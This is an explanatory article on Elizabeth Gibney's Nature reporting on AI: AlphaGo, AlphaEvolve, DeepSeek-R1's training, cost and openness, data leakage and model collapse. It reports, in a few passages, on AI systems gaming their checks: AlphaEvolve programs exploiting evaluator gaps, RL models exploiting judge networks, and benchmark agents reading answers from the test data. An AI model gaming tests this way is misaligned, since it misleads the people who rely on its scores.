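# Elizabeth Gibney's reporting on artificial intelligence for Nature

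## Gibney's work at Nature and the reports on DeepMind

Elizabeth Gibney is an English science journalist and a senior physics reporter at the journal Nature, who also covers artificial intelligence (AI). Gibney studied natural sciences at the University of Cambridge and took a master's degree in science communication at Imperial College London. According to a speaker biography, ScienceWriters meeting's *Elizabeth Gibney*, Gibney then spent two years as a staff writer at CERN, Europe's high-energy physics laboratory, worked for the science-policy publications Research Fortnight and Research Europe and then for Times Higher Education, and joined Nature in 2013. Gibney still writes mostly about physics. Scientific American, a US magazine that republishes some of Nature's news under licence, lists two dozen of Gibney's stories, of which only three are about AI. Since 2016, Gibney's AI reports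 have covered subjects including game-playing programs, the openness of language models, fraud in research and the European Union's AI law.

Nature publishes research papers reviewed by other specialists, and a separate staff of reporters writes news about science wherever it happens. Gibney therefore often covers a paper that the journal is publishing that week, as with the two Go-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented in 2016 and 2017. Such news reports add reactions from people who had no part in the work, though they are not a second peer review. When a company announces a result without going through a journal, those reactions may be the only outside check a reader gets.

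### AlphaGo

In January 2016 Gibney reported that a program called AlphaGo had beaten a professional at Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces. According to the bibliographic record of Nature's *Google AI algorithm masters ancient game of Go* (2016), deep-learning software had defeated a human professional for the first time. Silver and Hassabis (2016), two of AlphaGo's makers, wrote in a blog post that week, *AlphaGo*, that their company had invited Fan Hui, three times European champion, to its London office in October 2015 for five games behind closed doors. AlphaGo won all five. Experts had expected a computer to need at least ten more years to beat one of the game's elite professionals.

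Go had been difficult for computers because of its size. A chess program can play well by examining enormous numbers of continuations, but Go has more than a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) times as many possible games as chess. AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the search. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts those weights a little at a time until the network's output is close to the desired one.

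AlphaGo's first network, the policy network, predicts the next move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts until it predicted the human's choice 57% of the time, up from the previous record of 44%. Imitation alone would have produced a good copy of a human player, so DeepMind then used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and is rewarded for good outcomes. (The Chinese company DeepSeek later used the same principle to train its language model R1.) Versions of the network played thousands of games against each other, which strengthened the habits that led to wins. DeepMind also used such games to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

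To choose a move, AlphaGo combines the two networks with a procedure that programmers call Monte Carlo tree search:

1. The policy network picks out the few moves in the current position that look worth considering.
2. The program follows one of them, then a likely reply, then a likely answer to that, until it reaches a position some way ahead.
3. The value network estimates the winner from there, which saves searching every line to the end of the game.
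4. That estimate counts for or against each move on the path that led to the position.
5. After a great many of these simulated games, the program plays the move that has done best.

The policy network reduces the number of moves the search considers, and the value network reduces how far ahead it looks. Running on a single machine, the combined system won 499 of 500 games against the best other Go programs.

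In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, for a decade one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. In *What Google's winning Go algorithm will do next*, Gibney (2016) asked whether the methods would work beyond games. The article's PubMed index terms include diagnosis, language and smartphones, which suggest some of the possible applications. Silver and Hassabis had already mentioned climate modelling and disease analysis in January. Extending the methods to such uses is difficult because Go has advantages that a hospital setting lacks. Its rules are fixed, both players see everything, and each game ends with a winner, so a program can play itself any number of times and get a clear result every time.

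Gibney returned to the subject on 18 October 2017 with a report on AlphaGo Zero, headed "Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go". Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new program started from random play and learned only by playing itself, without human games. It had one network instead of two, took only the stones on the board as input, with no features designed by engineers, and did not use "rollouts", the fast random games that other Go programs play to the end to guess the winner.

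A change in what the network learned from made this possible. Earlier versions ran the tree search, made a move and discarded the search. As Quanta Magazine (2017) explained, AlphaGo Zero keeps the outcome of each search, and eventually of the game, and uses both to correct the network's estimates. A search looks further ahead than the network's first guess, so its result is usually better. The network learns to produce something like that result immediately, the next search starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats. After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips where the older program had used 48.

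By December 2017 DeepMind had a generalised version, AlphaZero, that also played chess and the Japanese game shogi better than the leading programs. This only partly answered the question of March 2016, since chess and shogi are also games. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, cautioned at the time that AlphaGo might contain its programmers' unspoken knowledge of how to build machines for problems like Go, and wanted tests in other domains. According to Quanta Magazine, the method is best suited to problems that require finding the best of a vast number of possibilities.

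### AlphaEvolve

Eight years later, DeepMind presented a system for roughly that kind of problem, though it works quite differently internally. Gibney's report on AlphaEvolve appeared on 14 May 2025, and Scientific American reprinted it as *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. DeepMind had published AlphaEvolve's predecessors in Nature, but it released AlphaEvolve in its own white paper.

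AlphaEvolve runs on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Because computer code is also text, an LLM can write and revise programs. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A user supplies a first program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate program and returns a score. The system then takes some earlier programs from a database, puts them and their scores into a prompt, and asks an LLM for a change to the code. It applies the change, runs the evaluator on the result and stores the new program with its score. Programs with good scores are more likely to be used as starting points for the next round, but the database also preserves some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. Two of Google's Gemini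 models wrote the changes, a fast one that produced many suggestions and a stronger one that occasionally produced better ones. The LLMs may suggest changes that make no sense, but these often do no harm because the resulting programs score badly and drop out.

Gibney's report gave two examples from Google's own operations, both on the word of Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science. The larger was a saving of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It came from the way Google assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can take no more jobs even if half its processor is idle, and that idle capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve's solution is a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory, then

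score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to a machine with a high score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to their minimum, 2, when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula steers each job to a machine where it would use up processor and memory at the same rate. Engineers tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that had played no part in the search, then put it to work across all of Google's data centres, where they measured the 0.7%. The figure is Google's own, but it comes from real use, and the formula is short enough for anyone to see why it might work.

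The second example, an improvement to Google's next AI chip, was smaller than it sounded. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that software used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement.

The AlphaEvolve result that drew the most attention was in mathematics. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and since a 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of smaller blocks, using his method twice reduces the 64 to 49. The entries of a 4×4 matrix can also be blocks, so saving one more multiplication matters more as matrices get larger. With AlphaEvolve's method, the work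 for large *n*×*n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's.

Gibney's report described the method as faster, "in some cases", than the fastest one known, Strassen's. The qualification matters because, as Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out soon afterwards, theorists already had methods whose work grows as about *n* to the power 2.37, though these are hopeless in practice. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, also observed that multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the 48-step method might need anything from 50 to 144 multiplications when used on ordinary numbers. Within the month, Dumas and Pernet (2025) answered that objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* by reworking AlphaEvolve's result so that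 it needed only fractions.

Davis also criticised the report, or at least its headline in Nature, "DeepMind unveils 'spectacular' general-purpose science AI". Davis considered "general-purpose" the exact opposite of the truth. DeepMind had used the term first, and the body of the report used it in a defensible sense. Mario Krenn of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, who also supplied the word "spectacular", told Gibney that most successful scientific AI so far had relied on a learning algorithm hand-crafted for one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaEvolve was general by comparison. A reader who saw only the headline would have understood it as a broader claim.

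The report also quoted two researchers with reservations. Huan Sun of the Ohio State University advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" until a broader community had tested the system. Simon Frieder, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of Oxford, thought the system would probably apply only to a "narrow slice" of tasks, those that can be framed as problems to solve through code. Frieder also preferred to wait for an open-source version, because DeepMind could change or withdraw its own version.

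Davis noted on 2 June 2025, less than three weeks after AlphaEvolve's announcement, that the programmer Asankhaya Sharma had released an open version called OpenEvolve. Others followed, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. The comparison is indirect because it sets new runs against figures from a white paper, but it does indicate that the method works outside Google.

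Sun's condition took longer to meet. In November 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that they had tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, was not fully independent, since one member had worked on the white paper and two others had suggested problems for it. But they did publish their failures, which Davis had complained of not seeing. They also found that programs sometimes earned high scores by exploiting gaps in the evaluator, for instance where it checked a condition only at sample points, and that results were much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt.

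In one experiment, a hint helped AlphaEvolve find smaller Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. On certain *q*×*q* grids, AlphaEvolve at first left out only on the order of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, a far larger number when *q* is large, and it soon found sets of that kind. The hint told it only that a better answer existed, which nobody can say with confidence about an unsolved problem.

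Estimates of the human effort depend on which work is counted. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead the system to valid solutions.

Kohli had told Gibney that the system was too resource-intensive to offer freely but that DeepMind wanted as many scientists as possible to have access. Google opened a private preview to cloud customers in December 2025 and general access in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects reports from the first outside users. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer to tune low-level code. A Google team used it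 to improve error-correcting software for PacBio, which makes DNA sequencers, and cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Google, which sells the system, selected these testimonials, and they include no failures. They still count against Davis's prediction that AlphaEvolve would be of little use to science outside mathematics. Sun's caution was right in May 2025, but enough people have since used the system to establish that it works, although how often it works is still unknown.

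Frieder's "narrow slice" has held up well as a description of AlphaEvolve, which suits problems in any subject as long as a program can score the solutions. DNA sequencing qualifies, but a great deal of pure mathematics does not. AlphaEvolve looks for examples, such as a smaller set or a quicker procedure. It cannot show that no better example exists, because its evaluator scores candidates one at a time and such a proof would have to cover all of them. Georgiev and colleagues said much the same, and judged it probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Its examples can still be used in work beyond this range. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve's construction to a second Google system, which wrote a proof that it worked, and a third system put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes structures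 found by AlphaEvolve that were used in new results in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute.

Frieder was speaking only of AlphaEvolve, and the limit held for AI in mathematics generally for only about eighteen months. Matrix multiplication is again the clearest example. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method, found by AI, whose work grows as *n* to the power 9/4, or 2.25, far below AlphaEvolve's 2.79 and the 2.37 that decades of human effort had reached. Shpilka (2026) worked through the method independently within weeks in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI followed with a 111-page preprint containing a proof, partly checked by computer, that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*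 that this result contradicts an old conjecture that the exponent is 2, which would make multiplying two large matrices hardly more work than copying them out. AlphaEvolve can search for better methods but cannot prove that none exists, which is the kind of problem OpenAI's system worked on in November.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

The Nobel Prize in Physics of October 2024 brought together Gibney's two subjects, physics and artificial intelligence. Gibney and Castelvecchi (2024) covered the award for Nature in *Physics Nobel scooped by machine-learning pioneers*. John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won for discoveries and inventions that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hopfield built a network that stores patterns and can restore one from a damaged copy. Hinton, according to The Decoder's *AI pioneers Hopfield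 and Hinton win Nobel Prize in Physics*, developed a method by which a network finds characteristic properties in data on its own. The units in Hopfield's network behave like the spins of atoms in a magnetic material, each pointing one of two ways and influencing the others. Every arrangement of the units has an energy, the stored patterns are at the low points of that energy, and a damaged pattern moves to the nearest one. The physicists Berloff and Laussy, in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, called it the first physics prize to go far outside the field's usual remit, to a topic in computer science. The doubt was about whether the work counted as physics, since the prize rewarded what other fields had built with ideas from physics and no new finding about matter or the universe.

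## DeepSeek-R1 and the question of how open a model is

Three months after that prize, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before answering). R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained weights. Gibney reported on it for Nature on 23 January, as New Atlas noted. According to an extract in Human Progress' *China’s cheap open AI model DeepSeek thrills scientists*, R1 matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model released the previous September, in early tests on certain tasks in chemistry, mathematics and coding. DeepSeek charged users about one-thirtieth of what o1 cost to run.

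US share prices fell sharply on the news. Scientists were more interested in a cheap reasoning model they could study. In February the scientific director of the Institute of Neuroscience at the Chinese Academy of Sciences praised the company for "full disclosure of technical details" in *Reflections on DeepSeek's breakthrough* (2025). That was too generous, since DeepSeek had not yet revealed what R1 cost to train.

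The cost came out on 17 September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's preprint (a paper posted publicly before review). Gibney covered it the same day in a report that Scientific American reprinted as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1 was apparently the first major LLM to go through peer review. By then users had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face and one of the paper's referees, told Gibney that the review was "a very welcome precedent", because outsiders can hardly judge a system's risks if its makers share nothing about how they built it.

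### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek started with V3, its existing base LLM, which was trained on web pages and e-books. Developers had usually taught such models to reason by giving them worked solutions to imitate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* that they suspected human examples might limit a model, so they gave V3 problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct ones. In mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it ran the model's program on test cases. The model also earned a reward for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nothing graded the reasoning itself. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also did not use another neural network as the judge at this stage, because a model can learn to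 exploit a judge's mistakes, as AlphaEvolve's programs exploited gaps in their evaluators.

A reward of 1 or 0 is a crude signal, since a right answer to a hard question should count for more than a right answer to an easy one. The usual remedy is to train a second network that estimates how much reward to expect, a relative of AlphaGo's value network. For an LLM that second network is about as large as the model itself. It also has a difficult job, because a model that reasons at length may later revise what it has written. DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score, called its advantage, depends on how it compares with the rest of the group:

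advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. If three answers are right and one is wrong, the right ones score only +0.58 each and the wrong one −1.73. Rare successes on hard questions and rare mistakes on easy ones therefore count heavily. If all the answers are right, or all wrong, the model has no difference in rewards to learn from. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with positive scores and less likely to produce the others, while limiting how much any one update can change it. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers.

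Gibney's report greatly condensed this, describing the model as scoring "its own attempts using estimates". For these problems, the checking program provides the scores, and the group's average replaces the second network's estimate. GRPO's main advantage is that it uses fewer computing resources. In a comparison on a smaller model, Guo and colleagues found that the standard method did almost as well once they had tuned it carefully.

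During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, finishing well above the average human competitor. Its answers grew longer, and it went back over its own work, using words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often as before. Memorised answers that the base model had seen online are unlikely to explain much of the result, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad that postdates the base model's training data.

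The report said that DeepSeek had used "pure reinforcement learning" to create R1. Strictly, that describes R1-Zero, which was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. The model imitated a few thousand worked solutions. These were R1-Zero's own correct answers, which human annotators and V3 had rewritten in a more natural style.
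2. It went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It imitated about 800,000 further examples. Some 600,000 were correct solutions sampled from the model at the previous stage, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. It went through reinforcement learning again, this time partly with neural networks that judged how helpful and harmless its answers were.

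The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek could use such judges in the last stage only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning solid. Even then, DeepSeek used them for just 400 steps. In longer runs, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

The scores suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable problems produced most of the reasoning ability and that the other stages made it usable. R1 did only slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME (79.8%) and worse on the Chinese olympiad (78.8%). On ArenaHard, which tests general helpfulness, R1 scored 92.3 against R1-Zero's 53.6. The later stages also led R1 to write out its reasoning in the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that this vivid style comes mainly from DeepSeek's engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.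 Gibney reported that the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions after comments from referees.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 in the paper's supplementary material. It calculated this from 147,000 hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, creating training examples for $10,000 and training R1 itself for $82,000. The two main runs used 512 chips for less than 12 days altogether. The $294,000 excludes salaries and DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a smaller model with other chips.

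The $294,000 figure also leaves out the cost of the base model, which Gibney reported as about $6 million. *DeepSeek for healthcare*, a medical review, gives the company's figure as $5.576 million. The $294,000 is therefore about 5% of the total. The subheading of the Scientific American reprint nevertheless said that a start-up had "made the market-shaking LLM for $300,000". As with AlphaEvolve's "general-purpose" headline, the body of the report was more precise, giving both sums and comparing the total with the tens of millions of dollars that rival models were thought to have cost.

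Still, the smaller figure means that a laboratory with a good base model could add reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars, which helps to explain why the method spread so quickly. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Gibney that almost all the reinforcement learning done on LLMs in 2025 might have drawn on R1 "one way or another". Tunstall said that other researchers were extending the methods beyond mathematics and coding.

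### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

According to media reports in January 2025, researchers at OpenAI thought that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which could also explain R1's low cost. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, is much cheaper than having it discover good answers for itself. DeepSeek openly distilled its own work, using R1's 800,000 training examples to improve six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

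DeepSeek's researchers responded to the suspicion in their exchanges with Nature's referees, stating that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They conceded that the base model had learned from the web, including whatever AI-generated text was there. In the paper's appendix, Guo and colleagues write that some of the web pages contained "a significant number" of answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have indirectly acquired knowledge from those models. They say they did not deliberately include such material in the final phase of the base model's training.

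Sun found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall could not be completely sure, but said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Those results are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy, though they cannot establish that nobody did. They also leave open how much the base model learned from OpenAI answers in its online training data. Guo and colleagues say that reinforcement learning worked because the base model had been trained on text containing a great deal of reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions. Outsiders would need that text to settle the matter, and DeepSeek has not published it.

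### R1 on scientific tasks

Gibney also asked how useful R1 still was to researchers eight months after its release. Sun called it "very competitive" and said that on ScienceAgentBench, a test Sun had helped to create, it was one of the best models at balancing ability with cost, though not the most accurate.

*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which has 102 tasks drawn from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and neuroscience. Nine specialists checked the tasks. In each one, an AI agent receives an instruction and a data set and has to write a complete program. One task is to train a model that predicts whether a drug is toxic, and another is to map the areas of Toronto that fire stations cover poorly. The program passes if its output meets a criterion set for that task,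 such as a minimum accuracy on drugs held back for testing. In preliminary trials some agents read the answers from the test data, so the team replaced those answers with dummy values.

These tasks are ordinary work for a scientist who can program, but the models of 2024 failed most of them. The best agent in the main comparison, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 32.4% when given three attempts at each task, or 34.3% with expert advice as well. An early version of o1 solved 42.2% but cost more than ten times as much.

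The 2024 scores predate R1. Its result comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project based at Princeton University that reruns such tests under standard conditions and has Sun as a contributor. In September 2025, the leaderboard's page *DeepSeek R1* showed that R1 had solved 24 of the 102 tasks (23.5%) for a total of $1.87. This was a single run, so it should not be compared with the best-of-three scores from 2024. No other model listed was both cheaper and more accurate, which is probably what Sun had in mind.

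The favourable verdict depended on R1's price, which varies because any company can host a model whose weights are public. The September page assumed $0.20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that R1 read and $0.80 per million that it wrote. A month later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used the hosting company Together.ai's rates of $3 and $7. At those rates, R1 did not offer the best accuracy for its cost on any of the paper's nine tests. By April 2026, the leaderboard's *ScienceAgentBench* page listed R1 with the same 23.5%, now at $18.24, while OpenAI's o4-mini had solved 27.5% for $3.95. Sun's remark was fair at the lower price but wrong at the higher one.

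### How open R1 is

Gibney had covered the openness of AI models before R1 existed. In *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open*, published on 19 June 2024, Gibney reported researchers' findings that companies such as Meta and Microsoft called their models open source while withholding important information. According to Nature's summary, which the Open Source Initiative reproduces, access to the code and training data of many supposedly open LLMs is restricted. This account draws only on the report's opening and summary.

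The term comes from software, where publishing the source code lets others understand, change and rebuild a program. A model's weights, which are billions of numbers, reveal less. A user can run or adapt the model without learning what it was trained on. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that people often apply ideas from open-source software to AI incorrectly. They add that claims of openness tend to draw attention away from how few companies dominate large-scale AI.

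The ranking in Gibney's report came from Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who judged each part of a system separately instead of sorting whole models into open and closed (*Rethinking open source generative AI*, 2024). They gave each part 1 point if it was open, half a point if it was partly open and none if it was closed, then ranked the systems by their totals. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the not-for-profit company OpenUK, called this sliding scale useful and practical, according to Lwin (2024), in *Nature reports Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open*. The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of the ranking, contrasts Meta's Llama models, where little is open except the weights, with the much more open OLMo from the research laboratory AllenAI.

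R1 gets a mixed result on the same three levels:

| Part | What outsiders can do if it is open | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, study and adapt the model | Open |
| Licence | Use and change it legally | Open |
| Documentation | Understand the method and imitate it | Open |
| Training code | Repeat the training | Partly open at most: the paper describes the software |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from | Closed, apart from descriptions and samples |

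R1 is released under the permissive MIT licence, according to *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China*. Its documentation is unusually full for a commercial model and includes training settings, prompts and the size of each data set, though much of this is in the supplement. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objects that the R1 paper's main text has one sentence on the training data. R1 is thus much more open than a model released with little besides its weights, but *China’s top 10 breakthroughs in science and technology in 2025* goes too far in calling it "fully open source".

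The missing data matters for judging R1's test scores as well as for the dispute with OpenAI. DeepSeek says it removed about six million texts from its mathematical training data because they might overlap with test questions. Its filter looked for matching runs of ten words, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrased question would get through. They accept that R1's scores on tests published before 2024 may be inflated as a result. Other researchers could measure any inflation if they had the data.

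Openness also carries safety risks. Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and noted that anyone with the weights can train the protections away. Advocates of openness told Gibney in 2024 that it boosts science and helps to hold AI's makers to account. The definition of open source also has legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act has lighter rules for open-source models.

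In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed models by some months. DeepSeek still competes mainly on price. Terminal-Bench now has a set of 70 scientific tasks that is harder than earlier tests like ScienceAgentBench. The best agent at launch solved 30% of them. In later results from Snorkel AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 68.1% for $4,997, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 15.7% for $386.

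## Reports on AI as a source of error and fraud in science

DeepSeek tried to filter test questions out of R1's training data. Such overlap is an example of data leakage, an error that also affects much simpler kinds of machine learning than LLMs. Gibney reported on data leakage in July 2022. She later reported on models trained on AI-generated text, in 2024, and on chatbots that help to fake research, in 2026.

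### Data leakage

The 2022 report covered *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a preprint by the Princeton University computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022). According to The Publication Plan's *Are your AI-generated data reproducible?* (2023), Gibney relayed their warning that many studies using machine learning may overstate their results.

Their concern was with studies that treat a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. If a model can predict a disease from brain scans, for example, the scans presumably contain information about the disease. To find out, researchers hold back part of their data, train the model on the rest and see how well it predicts the part it has not seen. Leakage occurs when the model is trained or tuned with information that it should not have at that point. Its score is then usually too high. Kapoor and Narayanan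 distinguish eight types of leakage, in three groups:

- **The training and test data are not properly separate.** Researchers may have no test set at all, leave duplicates in both sets, or use all the data when they fill in missing values or choose which measurements the model will use.
- **The model uses information it could not legitimately have.** One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
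- **The test data do not represent the cases the claim is about.** They may be older than the training data, come from the same patients, or leave out the difficult cases, as in a study of autism that excluded borderline diagnoses.

Choosing the measurements too early is an easy mistake to make. Suppose a researcher has data on 1,000 genetic variants in 20 patients. Each patient has a 50% chance of being ill and a 50% chance of carrying any given variant, and no variant predicts the illness. The probability that a given variant matches the illness in at least 15 of the 20 patients is about 2.1%, so about 21 of the 1,000 will do so by luck. If the researcher picks those 21 and only then divides the patients into ten for training and ten for testing, each chosen variant will match, on average, at least 7.5 of the ten test patients. That looks like an accuracy of 75% or more, but the accuracy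 on new patients would be 50%. The researcher could have avoided the error by dividing the patients first and using only the training group to choose variants.

The preprint drew on 20 papers from 17 fields in which other researchers had already documented such problems in a total of 329 studies. The peer-reviewed version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, drew on 22 papers but counted 294 affected studies. Recounting seems to explain much of the fall, since one review of radiology research contributed 62 studies to the preprint but only 16 to the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By May 2024 that list had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields.

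Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported problems, so these totals do not give an error rate. They consider the totals a lower bound because most reviewers had read only the published papers, not the code. The share of affected papers was very high in some fields, such as legal research, where one review found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked whether published findings would hold up after errors were corrected. They chose the prediction of civil war, where several papers claimed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a statistical method that political scientists had used for decades. Of 124 papers, 12 predicted civil war, tested the model on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these four were the only ones of the 12 to claim that complex models were better. Three had filled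 gaps in their data incorrectly, for instance by estimating missing values from the training and test data together. The fourth had used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome. After correction, complex models still did better in only one paper, and their lead there shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and nobody could have found the errors by reading the text.

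Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which researchers must justify, for instance, every kind of information their model uses. The sheet would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. However, nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that subtle leakage could still get past authors and reviewers who know little about machine learning. According to The Publication Plan, Gibney's report also mentioned existing checklists for medical trials of AI. Kapoor helped to organise a workshop on the problem, for which 1,200 people registered.

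It is less clear that machine learning itself is to blame. In *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning*, Argamon (2019) had already objected to earlier headlines about a "crisis", which were prompted by a talk Genevera Allen of Rice University gave. Argamon argued that the researchers in Allen's examples had misused their tools and failed to control their analyses, as scientists have always done. Influential studies in the 1930s found that preschool education raised children's IQ. Critics showed by 1940 that statistical artefacts could explain the result, but nobody concluded that statistics was causing a crisis in science.

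Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They list hype, inadequate expertise and a lack of common standards among the causes, and they found that leakage inflated the scores of simple models as well. But their civil-war study also suggests that the choice of tool matters. A complex model can fit a spurious pattern more easily than a simple one, so leakage tends to favour the complex model and is likely to bias comparisons between the two in the same direction each time. Ready-made software also lets people build such models without much training. Argamon is right that the remedy is better method, but the tool is still relevant. Gibney's headline, as quoted in Austgate's *ML and a looming replicability crisis*, was a question about whether machine learning could "fuel" a crisis, and the evidence supports that more modest wording.

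### Model collapse

By 2024 the worry had moved to the data AI models learn from. On 24 July Nature published Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, and Gibney (2024) covered it the same day in *AI models fed AI-generated data quickly spew nonsense*. According to the one-line summary in her article's bibliographic record, researchers gave successive versions of an LLM information produced by earlier versions, which led to rapid collapse. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

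Shumailov and colleagues began with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. This reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. The model then took each block of 64 tokens in the articles and predicted the next 64, producing an artificial data set as large as the original. Each later model trained on the previous model's output and generated a new set. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a garbled but recognisable continuation about churches. By the ninth generation, the continuation had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

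The output about jackrabbits can fairly be called "nonsense", but the average decline was less dramatic. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that in a 2023 version of the experiment, perplexity rose, fell slightly and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

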